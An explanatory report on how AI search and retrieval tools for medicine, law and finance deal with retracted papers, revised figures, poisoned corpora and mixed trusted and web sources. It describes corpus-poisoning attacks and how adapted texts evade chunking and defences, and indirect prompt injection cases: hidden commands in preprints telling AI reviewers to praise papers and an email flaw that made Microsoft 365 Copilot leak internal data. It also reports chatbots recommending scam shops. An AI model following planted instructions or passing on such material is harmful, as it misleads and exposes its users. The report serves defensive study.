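When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper generally stays online with a notice. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a breast cancer paper that a journal retracted on 12 May 2025. Both the publisher's site and PubMed displayed a prominent red warning, so the open web marked the outdated material well in this case, at least on those pages. A tool that copied the paper into its database before the retraction would have no warning unless it checked for updates.

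Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. A tool passed only if it handled all five questions correctly.

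| Tool | Papers handled fully correctly, of 15 | Retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning, of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three are specialist research tools. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on static databases that don't regularly synchronise with PubMed or similar services, though the test could not confirm this. The team also tried OpenEvidence on some of the papers, and it did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. The sample is small and the tests date from mid-2025, but the results are a strong reason not to assume that a collection limited to scientific papers is up to date.

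Models are unlikely to recognise a retraction from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted papers. They answered that the paper had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. There were 55 false alarms among 34,070 sound papers.

Even when an AI tool finds a retracted paper, it may not warn the user about the retraction. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked ChatGPT-4o 93 questions, each based on the conclusion of a retracted stem-cell paper. It relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, and about 47 of those mentioned the retraction. Using the papers was reasonable because the questions pointed directly at them, but more than a third of the 74 answers gave no warning.

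### Restated accounts and moving prices

Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million for 2024. A year later it reports $48 million for 2025 and corrects the 2024 figure to $42 million. An analyst who takes each year's profit from that year's report will be using genuine filings but will conclude that profit fell by 4%, when it rose by 14%.

US rules give a listed company four business days to announce that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published. The corrected accounts can follow months later. For a smaller error, the company may only correct the earlier figures shown for comparison in its next report. In either case, the original filing stays on the SEC's website with no warning of the error in its text. A search for "2024 annual report" will probably return the original first.

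Figures can also change when nobody has made a mistake. A company that sells a division usually removes the division's results from the earlier years it reports, so that readers can compare those years with the current one. A database may store the original figure, the revised one or both, so an AI tool needs data that labels each figure as original or revised. The SEC's free structured data gives the filing date with each figure, so software can select the latest version. Tests may understate this problem, because benchmark designers have a reason to leave such companies out, as *FinVerBench* did when the companies' data was inconsistent.

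New information usually reaches the web first, but share prices are an exception. A licensed feed can deliver a price within a fraction of a second, while a free web page may show one that is fifteen minutes old, or as old as the search engine's last visit. Even a closed source that is refreshed nightly leaves an analyst a day behind. An answer that includes a price therefore needs to give the time of that price as well as the date.

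### Dates, flags and searches for later events

The simplest remedy is to attach a date to every passage and use it when ranking results, which ordinary retrieval doesn't do. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A search that compares meaning gives the two versions almost the same score. *VersionRAG* (2025) instead records how each document's versions relate to one another. On its own test questions, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

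A tool must also use the right date. A regulation may come out in March and take effect the following January, and a tool that always prefers the newest text would apply it too early. Regulations usually state when they take effect, but *TimelyRAG* (2026), which ranks passages by how well their dates fit the question, notes that such dates are harder to get from documents that don't usually state them. If a new guideline drops a recommendation without saying so, only a comparison with the old version will reveal the change.

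Telling the model to prefer newer evidence helps a little. When Zeng and colleagues added that instruction, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that included the whole change stayed almost the same.

Validity flags allow more of the checking for outdated sources to happen before the model starts writing, as long as the retrieval software passes them on. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for US cancer guidelines that labels updated documents and checks each finished answer against the most recent version. The check can mark a claim as outdated only by quoting the newer passage that replaced it, which stops the model from relying on its memory of older guidelines.

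The results were mixed on questions that set an outdated standard beside the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system got 59.3% fully correct, compared with 43.5% to 50.9% for three ordinary retrieval systems. With DeepSeek-R1, it got 50.9%, behind all three, the best of which got 62.0%. Gemini got 56.5% with no documents, so most of the system's success with Gemini on these questions may have come from the model's training.

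The most direct remedy is for the tool to run a second search, after finding a document, for anything that has happened to that document since its date. For a court decision, it would look for later cases that overrule it. For a paper, it would look up the identification number in PubMed or Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, as Labenbacher and colleagues recommend. For a set of accounts, it would open the company's later filings. The lookup for papers uses few resources and needs no judgement from the model, so it is hard to excuse a medical tool that skips it. Staff at BMJ Best Practice routinely search for papers that journals have retracted since its articles cited them.

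None of this helps a doctor who still relies in September on an answer that was correct in March. OpenEvidence's *Receive new evidence updates on previous questions* describes a feature that emails users when a new study is relevant to a question they asked earlier, though the feature does not cover follow-up questions.

Marking old versions takes more work than deleting them, but it keeps them available to professionals, who sometimes need them. A lawyer in a malpractice case has to know what the guideline recommended on the day of the operation, and an analyst studying how investors reacted to a profit figure needs the figure they saw at the time. Models are poor at recalling old versions on their own. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 about earlier versions of guidelines, it was right 37.7% of the time without research tools and 51.9% of the time with the better set of tools.

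## How can false material get into each kind of source?

Anyone can put a false page on the open web, and AI assistants have repeated one within a day. Getting a false document into a closed collection is much harder, but it has happened with journal articles, court rulings and company news. A false document in a closed collection may do more damage than one on the web, because the software and the reader both treat the collection as reliable. Filters that check documents during or after the search stop most known attacks in laboratory tests, but they are less effective against false documents that read like genuine ones.

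### Three conditions

A planted text changes an answer only if it is in the corpus, the search retrieves it for the user's question, and the model repeats what it says. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(in the corpus) × P(retrieved, once in) × P(repeated, once retrieved)

Suppose a supplement seller invents a clinical trial to persuade doctors that its pill lowers blood pressure. The made-up percentages below show how the three terms interact.

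| | Open web | Licensed journals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The invented trial gets into the corpus | 90% | 1% |
| The search retrieves it | 10% | 30% |
| The model repeats its claim | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of success | 3.6% | 0.24% |

On the web, the supplement's seller needs only a page that a search engine picks up. But that page competes with thousands of others about blood pressure, and the model may notice that the site sells the pill. A journal will probably reject the seller's trial. If it doesn't, the article may be one of very few on the supplement, so the search finds it easily, and the model has instructions to rely on the product's sources. In this example, closing the corpus makes the seller 90 times less likely to get false material in, but only 15 times less likely to succeed.

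The seller can also make many attempts. If each succeeded or failed independently, twenty web pages would give a 52% chance that at least one works. The true figure would be lower, because a search engine that leaves out one page will often leave out the others for the same reason. Twenty fake papers would give about a 5% chance and would cost far more.

### Five texts among millions

In 2023, researchers showed that they could write passages that a search system would retrieve for questions on unrelated subjects. Most later work builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Wei Zou and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each test question and added five texts supporting it to a collection of millions. The models gave that answer about 90% of the time.

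One of those collections contains 2,681,468 documents (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025, *RAGPart & RAGMask*), so the five planted texts made up about one in 536,000. Its size gave little protection because the search returns the closest matches to the question, and Zou's team had written the planted texts to be the closest.

Models also tend to follow a retrieved document when it contradicts what they learned in training. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 questions from each of three public test sets. Without documents, it answered 82% to 94% correctly. When the collection contained texts from the *PoisonedRAG* attack, it answered 2% to 12% correctly.

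Planting more texts made the attack succeed more often. In another test, on the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, one planted text produced the attacker's answer to 20% to 33% of the questions, and five texts did so for 64% to 88%.

All of these experiments start with the false texts already in the collection, so their success rates combine only the second and third terms of the product. Anyone assessing a closed database still has to multiply those rates by the chance of getting a false text into it. A reported success rate of 90% doesn't mean that an outsider has a 90% chance of corrupting Westlaw.

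#### Attacks that fail, and attacks that adapt

Early tests also used a simpler search than commercial tools do, without splitting documents into passages or reranking the results. Nie, Li and colleagues (*When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, 2026) repeated three known attacks on six models, with and without these steps.

| System under attack | Three older attacks succeed | Adapted attack succeeds |
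| --- | --- | --- |
| Search only | 84–96% | 90–96% |
| Documents split and reranked | 12–37% | 89–96% |
| Four published defences, one at a time | Not tested | 65–86% |

Splitting a planted document into passages tends to separate the words that match the question from the false answer. When the passages were 128 characters long, the best-matching passage kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. The reranker also ranks passages higher when they answer the question directly, which fragments rarely do.

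Ordinary engineering meant to improve answers had therefore also weakened the attacks. But an attacker who expected this protection could get around it. When Nie and colleagues wrote new texts in which each passage made sense alone and answered the question directly, the attacks' success rate returned to roughly its original level. When they optimised the texts only to match the question, the rate fell to about 15%.

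The adapted texts resemble a clear but incorrect encyclopaedia entry more than computer hacking. This makes them harder to filter out and means that someone with no technical skill could write something similar.

The systems in this experiment were fairly easy to attack. Even without an attack they answered only 38% to 58% of the questions correctly, and the attacker had open copies of software similar to the victim's. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current commercial tool would probably resist better, but the experiment included no legal, medical or financial product.

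### Planted pages on the open web

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on his own little-read website. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

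Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false ranking, according to the part of Germain's article that the Namibian Sun (2026) reprinted. The other chatbots sometimes remarked that the ranking might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

He chose a subject that no other page covered. The search had nothing else to retrieve, and the model had nothing to compare the claim with, so both the second and third terms were high. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

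Professionals ask about subjects on which little has been written, such as rare diseases and private companies. Closed collections often lack the answers, so users are more likely to turn to the web.

Search results on a well-documented subject are harder to corrupt. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at avoiding uncritical repetition, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists and fact-checkers have written a great deal about such stories, so a search usually returns the correction along with the false story.

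The result is also more encouraging than that of a March 2025 NewsGuard audit, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites about a third of the time. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but the newer chatbots can clearly handle some coordinated campaigns.

#### Commercial content

Most people who write pages to influence AI answers want to sell something. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, describes research in which changes to public web content altered AI tools' answers. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI tools will use them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, so it is hard to say where poisoning begins.

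Germain found that an AI tool's account of a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had posted online, and that some answers to financial questions drew on sponsored articles. He also told Scientific American about a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In around 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

A false claim can get in through a post on an existing website. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news article, covers research at Cornell University in which a short comment on the discussion site Reddit could sway AI search. A reputable site may still publish text from strangers, so a list of trusted domains protects a tool only if the sites on it control what they publish.

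Models often pass on a bad source without a warning. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, and counted the answers that showed fake, cloned or otherwise risky shops. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's did so. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. Smaller brands fared worst, as one would expect if impostors benefit when little is written about a brand.

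#### What removed the false claim

Google and ChatGPT stopped crediting Germain with his title after the story spread. Gizmodo found a Google summary stating that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. The corrections came after several large publications covered the experiment, and a fake study of an obscure medical product is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

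Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the title with her own invented contest and failed. Germain thinks his claim had more support in search results by then, because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it. Those articles said the claim was false, but they still put it and his name on more pages.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted text can contain commands as well as false claims. A language model receives the product's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call this indirect prompt injection in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval tools. For this kind of attack, the third condition is that the model follows the text instead of repeating it.

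In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden commands, written in white type or in print too small to read, in 17 papers on a public preprint server. The commands told any AI system reviewing the paper to give a positive review. Most of the papers were in computer science, but the method could be used in any field. A human editor who reads such a paper on the page will not see the command, so editorial review alone won't keep it out of a vetted collection.

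The harm can go beyond a wrong answer. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's own emails and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden commands that could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. The source was closed in that only employees could read it, but anyone with an employee's email address could add to it.

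False material can also get into tools that search a customer's own documents. A lawyer in a lawsuit uploads thousands of pages from the other side, an analyst uploads a presentation from a company that wants investment, and a clinic scans letters that patients bring in. People with an interest in the tool's answer wrote many of these files, though vendors often describe them as the customer's trusted material.

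In some attacks, which Tran and colleagues class as backdoors, the tool retrieves the planted text only when a question contains a particular word or phrase, so a buyer who tries out the tool on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

### False documents in vetted collections

The safest collection is one that nobody can add to. An attacker would have to break into the server to plant false material in the frozen Icelandic archive that Einarsson and colleagues tested. But the archive still contains any mistakes its editors missed. Commercial collections grow every day, and each addition could introduce false material.

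**Medicine.** On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients, which found that those given hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial in response. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company that refused to let independent auditors examine them. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere data the same day. A tool that searched only leading medical journals would have had both papers among its sources.

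Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or plagiarised articles to researchers who need publications, work on a large scale. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, largely because fraudsters had manipulated the peer review of its special issues. PubMed indexed many of the journals involved. Hindawi belonged to Wiley, which now licenses journals to OpenEvidence. The retractions show that a large, reputable publisher can publish thousands of bad papers before anyone stops it, though they don't show that any of those papers reached OpenEvidence.

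**Law.** A legal database is supposed to reproduce court rulings exactly, including their mistakes. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that do not exist. A month later two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations, and later said that staff members had used AI tools in drafting them. A citator would have had no basis for flagging these rulings when they came out, since no later court had criticised them.

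Even a ruling that exposes an invented case can spread it. The judge usually has to name the case to explain the problem, so the name ends up in a genuine opinion in a trusted database. If the software cuts the opinion into passages, the citation and the statement that it is fictitious may fall in different passages.

Official financial filings can be false too. In May 2015 someone used the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce a takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon from a bidder that did not exist. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20%. The SEC publishes filings as they arrive and does not check that each one is true, so a tool that searches only SEC filings relies on the honesty of whoever files them.

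In August 2000 a former employee of Internet Wire, a press release distributor, used his knowledge of its procedures to send out a fake announcement about the technology company Emulex. It said that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. Financial news services including Bloomberg reported it, and the shares lost more than half their value in about 15 minutes.

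The Emulex hoax combined an insider's knowledge with a compromised supplier. AI products have similar suppliers, such as the JD Supra feed in CoCounsel and the free archive of court opinions that several smaller legal tools probably share. False material from an error or break-in at a shared supplier would reach every product that uses that supplier, and customers could not spot it by comparing those products.

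### Does a trusted name make errors last longer?

A false item does harm for as long as people ask questions that retrieve it. The expected number of wrong answers is roughly the chance of success multiplied by the number of relevant questions per day and the number of days before someone removes the item. In the supplement example, success was 15 times as likely on the web as in the journals. If doctors asked both tools equally often, the fake journal article would do as much harm in fifteen months as the fake web page would in one.

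A false claim in an obscure journal article could quite plausibly go unnoticed. Readers check a licensed journal less often than an unfamiliar website, and other articles that cite the claim repeat it in respectable sources. The Surgisphere affair was one of the most publicised scandals in medical publishing, yet when *Science* magazine examined 200 articles that cited the two retracted papers after their withdrawal, more than half relied on them without mentioning the retractions.

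But a well-known publisher can also correct its collection faster. Its customers report mistakes, and it can delete or label a document once for everyone, which no one can do for copies across the web. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 13 days, partly because it had already changed the course of a large trial and outside scientists were examining it closely. The Emulex hoax lasted about an hour. How quickly each was corrected seems to have depended on how much attention it received, and a trusted name mostly increased the number of people who relied on it in the meantime. No study has measured this for answers from AI tools.

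Deleting a document may not stop an AI tool from retrieving it. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Copilot exposed the contents of a supposedly deleted confidential document. A publisher that withdraws a false article therefore needs to check that it is also gone from the search index and any caches.

### Defences during the search

Some defences are meant to keep planted texts from being retrieved. The simplest is to filter out text that reads oddly, since some attacks add strings of meaningless words to match a question. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Untouched documents scored 143, and texts with meaningless strings scored as high as 12,021. But planted texts in normal English scored between 53 and 119, so they looked more natural than the real documents and passed the filter.

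RAGPart is one of two proposed defenses that don't depend on style. It cuts each document into fragments, converts each fragment into numbers and averages the numbers for different combinations of fragments. It searches once with each set of combinations and keeps the documents that appear most often. Any part of a genuine document usually resembles the whole, but words inserted to attract the search affect only a few fragments.

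Suppose a document has five fragments, two of which contain inserted words, and the system uses groups of three. Nine of the ten possible groups include at least one bad fragment, so combining the text before converting it would corrupt nearly every group. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single bad fragment enough to make it harmless. On that assumption, only the three groups that contain both bad fragments are corrupted, and the other seven outvote them.

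RAGMask checks the documents that the search has ranked highly. It hides one short stretch of a document at a time and measures again how well the document matches the question. If hiding a few words makes the match much weaker, those words were probably put there to make the document rank highly, so RAGMask removes them and ranks the documents again.

The team tested RAGPart and RAGMask against four attacks, using four search models and two collections, one of general questions and one of financial questions and answers. Both methods cut the success of every attack. RAGPart stopped slightly more of the planted documents, while RAGMask kept more of the useful ones but needs more computing for each question.

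Neither method can stop a plain falsehood that is on topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It matches a question about France's capital because it is about that subject, and a search model measures what a text is about, not whether it is true. Fake trials, invented rulings and hoax takeover bids are falsehoods of this kind, so the two methods would do little against the most realistic threats to a vetted collection.

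### Defences after the search

Other defences compare the retrieved documents with one another before the model writes its answer. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed that planted texts supporting the same false answer resemble one another more than genuine documents do. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the most suspicious group of three or more, judged by its size, how alike its members are and how closely they match the question.

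With five planted texts per question, GuardRAG reduced average attack success rates across six models to between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the attack and the set of questions. An attacker who knew how GuardRAG worked and varied the texts so they wouldn't form a group succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% against an undefended system on the same set of questions. GuardRAG also can't do much against one or two planted texts, which are too few to form a group.

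Software that filters out false documents can mistake agreement among honest sources for a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues supplied several correct passages that paraphrased one another, GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Such a filter could delete the best-supported answer, which would be a serious fault in law, where dozens of courts may state a settled rule in almost the same words, and in medicine, where guidelines repeat each other's recommendations.

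TRACE, a detector introduced in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It is designed to raise an alarm when the same few words strongly influence the model in several retrieved documents. In the paper's balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned document sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. In a small group of 17 questions for which several clean documents supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

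Even a 13% false-alarm rate may be too high for everyday work. If one question in 1,000 retrieves planted texts, TRACE would usually catch it, but would also raise about 130 false alarms on the others. A lawyer would soon start ignoring them. The detector makes more sense on the open web or after an incident, when planted texts are more likely.

#### Checking each answer separately

ShieldRAG has the model write a separate answer from each retrieved document, then runs a new search for each of those answers, excluding the documents that produced them. The model discards claims that conflict or lack support and combines the rest with what it learned in training.

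Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question, drawn from three kinds of attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the planted texts succeeded on 5% to 14% of questions with a filter in place, compared with 64% to 88% without a defence. In a separate test on 100 questions, an attacker who knew the filter's settings and rewrote the texts up to ten times raised the success rate from 20% to 27%. The filter's extra searches and answers also make the tool slower and more expensive, which matters less for a legal memo than for a quick question about a dose.

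Part of this strength comes from the model's memory. When Wei and colleagues removed that step on one set of questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 68% and the attack's success rose from 5% to 14%. These were general questions that a model can often answer without documents, but professionals often need a tool because the answer is new or obscure. A defence that favours memory could treat a genuine new ruling like a planted one. A lawyer who asked about *Humphrey's Executor* in July 2026, for example, would have wanted the model to rely on the week-old opinion over what it had learned in training.

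These defences all work on whatever the search returns, so they could run on a closed database as well as on the web. The owner of a closed database can also screen material before adding it, for example by confirming a press release with the company, comparing a ruling with the court's own copy or stripping invisible text from a file. If the owner records who added each document and when, staff can trace everything that came from a supplier that turns out to be compromised. On the open web, the operator of an AI tool can only block sites that supply false material as they are found.

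## Can a tool combine vetted sources with web search safely?

A combined tool can be safer than plain web search if software, and not only the model's instructions, limits where it searches. In an Icelandic experiment, asking a model to prefer trusted sites changed few of its citations. An enforced list of allowed sites works better, but the tool can still retrieve anything those sites publish. Many tools also label their sources, but there is little evidence that professionals pay attention to the labels.

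Developers combine the two kinds of source in five main ways.

| Design | What happens after a question | Coverage | Freshness | Exposure to planted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforced allow-list | The search tool returns only pages from listed sites | Only what those sites publish | As current as the sites | Low, except through the listed sites |
| Preference in the prompt | The model searches the whole web, with instructions to favour listed sites | Same as the open web | Same as the open web | Nearly the same as the open web |
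| Vetted first, web as fallback | The tool searches its collection, then the web if the collection falls short | Close to the open web | Good only if the web search runs | Only on questions that reach the web |
| Both together, with labels | The tool searches both every time and marks where each source came from | Highest | New pages arrive alongside old ones | Same as the open web, on every question |
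| Scope set by the user | The user picks the collection, the web or both before asking | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

### Asking the model and restricting the search

In April 2026, Einarsson and colleagues tested the effect of listing preferred domains in the prompt. They put their 287 questions about Iceland and the EU to Gemini 3 Pro twice with the same web search tool, once with instructions that included a list of trusted domains to prefer and once with that part deleted and everything else unchanged. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer, and the team counted the citations that led to a listed domain.

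| | With the list | Without the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 275 | 274 |
| Citations | 1,183 | 1,330 |
| Share of citations to listed domains | 21% | 12% |
| Citations to listed domains, per answer | about 0.9 | about 0.6 |
| Other citations, per answer | about 3.4 | about 4.3 |

The list added roughly one trusted citation for every three answers. Four out of five citations still went elsewhere.

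Some of those other citations were good. The instructions allowed other reputable sources where the list lacked material, and the list omitted the public broadcaster RÚV and the main sites of two mainstream news outlets, Vísir and mbl.is. Those three supplied 208 of the roughly 935 unlisted citations in the run with the list. A better list would have raised the 21%, though probably not close to full compliance.

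The model cited RÚV 50 times in each run of the experiment, but the version of the service that the reviewers had assessed never cited it. Both used the same questions, model and search tool, and nearly the same instructions. The only known differences were that the experiment required citations in a fixed format and took place a few days apart from the other run. An organisation that checks its tool's sources only once, before launch, can't assume that they will stay the same after a small technical change.

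Consumer Reports advises people with health questions to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals. "Only" is stronger than "prefer", and newer models may follow it better. But the chatbot may still use other sources, and someone who types the instruction may wrongly believe they have restricted the search.

A restriction in software works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. According to OpenAI's documentation for agents, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn on the search tool if the developer has left it out. An allow-list works the same way, because the model never receives pages from other sites. The neurology experiment in which approved websites raised scores used a software restriction rather than an instruction in the prompt.

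Developers still need to test the restriction. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. This is weak evidence, because another user could not reproduce the fault and the original poster didn't see it again in a few later runs. The check is easy because OpenAI's tool can return every address it consulted, and a few lines of code can compare them with the list.

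Searching and opening pages may also need separate limits. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of its desktop app in which a network allow-list controls which pages the app can open, while the company hosting the model runs the search. A firm that sets only the allow-list could still receive search extracts from unlisted sites.

### When the trusted site is the problem

An allow-list names sites, not pages, and a site can change in three ways that the list won't register.

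Attackers can break into a trusted website. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* reports that spammers filled a US health department domain about vaccines with thousands of AI-generated articles. The articles were about topics such as video games and restaurants, so a doctor's search would probably not have found them, but the spammers could also have posted a false vaccination schedule. According to Gizmodo, scammers have planted fake customer service numbers on government and university sites, and AI search tools have repeated those numbers to users.

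A vetted site can also change owners. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes charities whose web addresses expired and became gambling sites, which ChatGPT still treated as trustworthy. Someone therefore has to recheck the list of vetted sites regularly, and a longer list needs more checking.

The hardest case is when a site's rightful owner changes its content. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its vaccine safety page to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence based, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the agency did so at the behest of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although a large body of research has disproved a link between vaccines and autism.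 The CDC's site is one of the five in the example list that OpenAI gives developers for medical questions.

Anthropic's tool accepts either allowed sites or blocked sites in a request, but not both. To exclude one bad page from the CDC's site, a hospital using an allowed list would have to name the site's acceptable sections one by one.

### When should the tool turn to the web?

In a fallback design, either the model or the software decides when to fall back. Anthropic leaves this decision to the model by default. A developer can encourage more searching through the prompt, but the model may not comply. If the software decides, it has to recognise a failed search correctly. Anthropic's tool returns an empty list, not an error message, when a search matches nothing, so a fallback that waits for an error would not start.

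Einarsson and colleagues' results from the Icelandic archive allow a rough estimate of how a simple trigger would perform. Suppose the software searched the web whenever the archive version's answer included its notice that the archive lacked enough information. That notice appeared in 70% of the archive answers, although reviewers found that only about 52% failed to answer the question. For every 100 questions, the trigger would correctly send about 45 to the web, send another 25 or so that reviewers considered answered, and miss about 7 that the archive had not answered.

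The web would then contribute to 70 of the 100 answers, including those on the obscure subjects that are easiest to poison. This fallback would therefore reduce exposure to planted text much less than one might expect.

#### One clinical question, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a worried parent asks a paediatrician whether vaccines can cause autism, and the paediatrician puts the question to the hospital's tool. The tool first searches the hospital's own collection, where the most recent relevant document is a 2023 guideline stating that studies have found no link.

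Next, the tool checks whether the passages contain a definite answer. They do, so it correctly answers "no" without searching the web.

The same procedure fails for a question about sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that lost its US approval for bladder cancer. If the collection holds only an older guideline that recommends the drug, the passages again contain a definite answer. Because the tool searches the web only when an answer is missing, it relies on the guideline and recommends a treatment that US regulators no longer approve for the disease.

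The obvious fix is to add a second trigger that starts a web search whenever the newest passage is more than, say, a year old. The vaccine question would then lead to a web search too. If that search covers only the five sites in OpenAI's example, it finds the CDC's page, which was revised more than two years after the guideline and presents the question as open.

The tool now has an older vetted guideline that disagrees with a newer page from a trusted government site. No simple rule for choosing between them gives the right answer to both questions.

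| Rule | Vaccines and autism | Sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the newest source | Wrong | Right |
| Follow the vetted collection | Right | Wrong |
| Follow the government agency | Wrong | Right |

A better procedure is to look for what happened between the two dates. For the cancer drug, a regulator's decision explains the difference, and the tool can confirm that decision in official records. For the vaccines, the tool can search PubMed for studies published since 2023. The research still shows no link, so the agency's position changed without new evidence to support it.

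The tool should then answer no, cite the research, and add that the CDC changed its page in November 2025, which is useful to the paediatrician because the parent may have read that page. Just showing the guideline and the CDC page side by side would be worse, since a hurried reader could mistake their disagreement for a real scientific dispute.

This procedure takes at least three searches and some judgement from the model. If the extra search doesn't settle the matter, the tool should describe the conflict and leave the decision to the doctor.

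### Searching both at once

When a tool searches its collection and the web together, the model may receive one guideline and several web pages at once. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 freely downloadable models handle such a mixture. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables came from different sources and differed in one detail, and the model had to choose the correct version.

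The models generally trusted government sources most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media accounts least. But when the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to its version, even if both copies came from the same account.

This is a serious weakness for a combined tool, because dozens of websites may copy one press release while the guideline that contradicts it appears only once. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Retraining one small model worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79%.

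The experiment also suggests a simpler remedy. When Schuster and colleagues listed two agreeing social media accounts above a single table, the models still chose the government's version. A tool could merge copied passages and list their sources together before passing them to the model. The test used invented facts, multiple-choice answers and older models, so current products may be less easily swayed.

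Combining private documents with web search also risks leaking confidential information. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the model to put a client's details into its next search query, which would send them outside the firm. OpenAI therefore advises developers to run public web searches and lookups in private records as separate requests, so that the model cannot search the web while it has the private records.

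### Do professionals notice source labels?

Labels help only if people read and act on them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a typical design. Under each answer, the assistant lists the patient documents and external references it consulted, and a doctor can open them without leaving the record system. But the list can appear collapsed, and a doctor who doesn't expand it won't see the titles or dates.

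The closest evidence suggests that professionals may not notice weak sources. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that when physicians assessed answers to complex medical questions, their satisfaction did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations. It concluded that doctors should not be the gatekeepers who validate such information.

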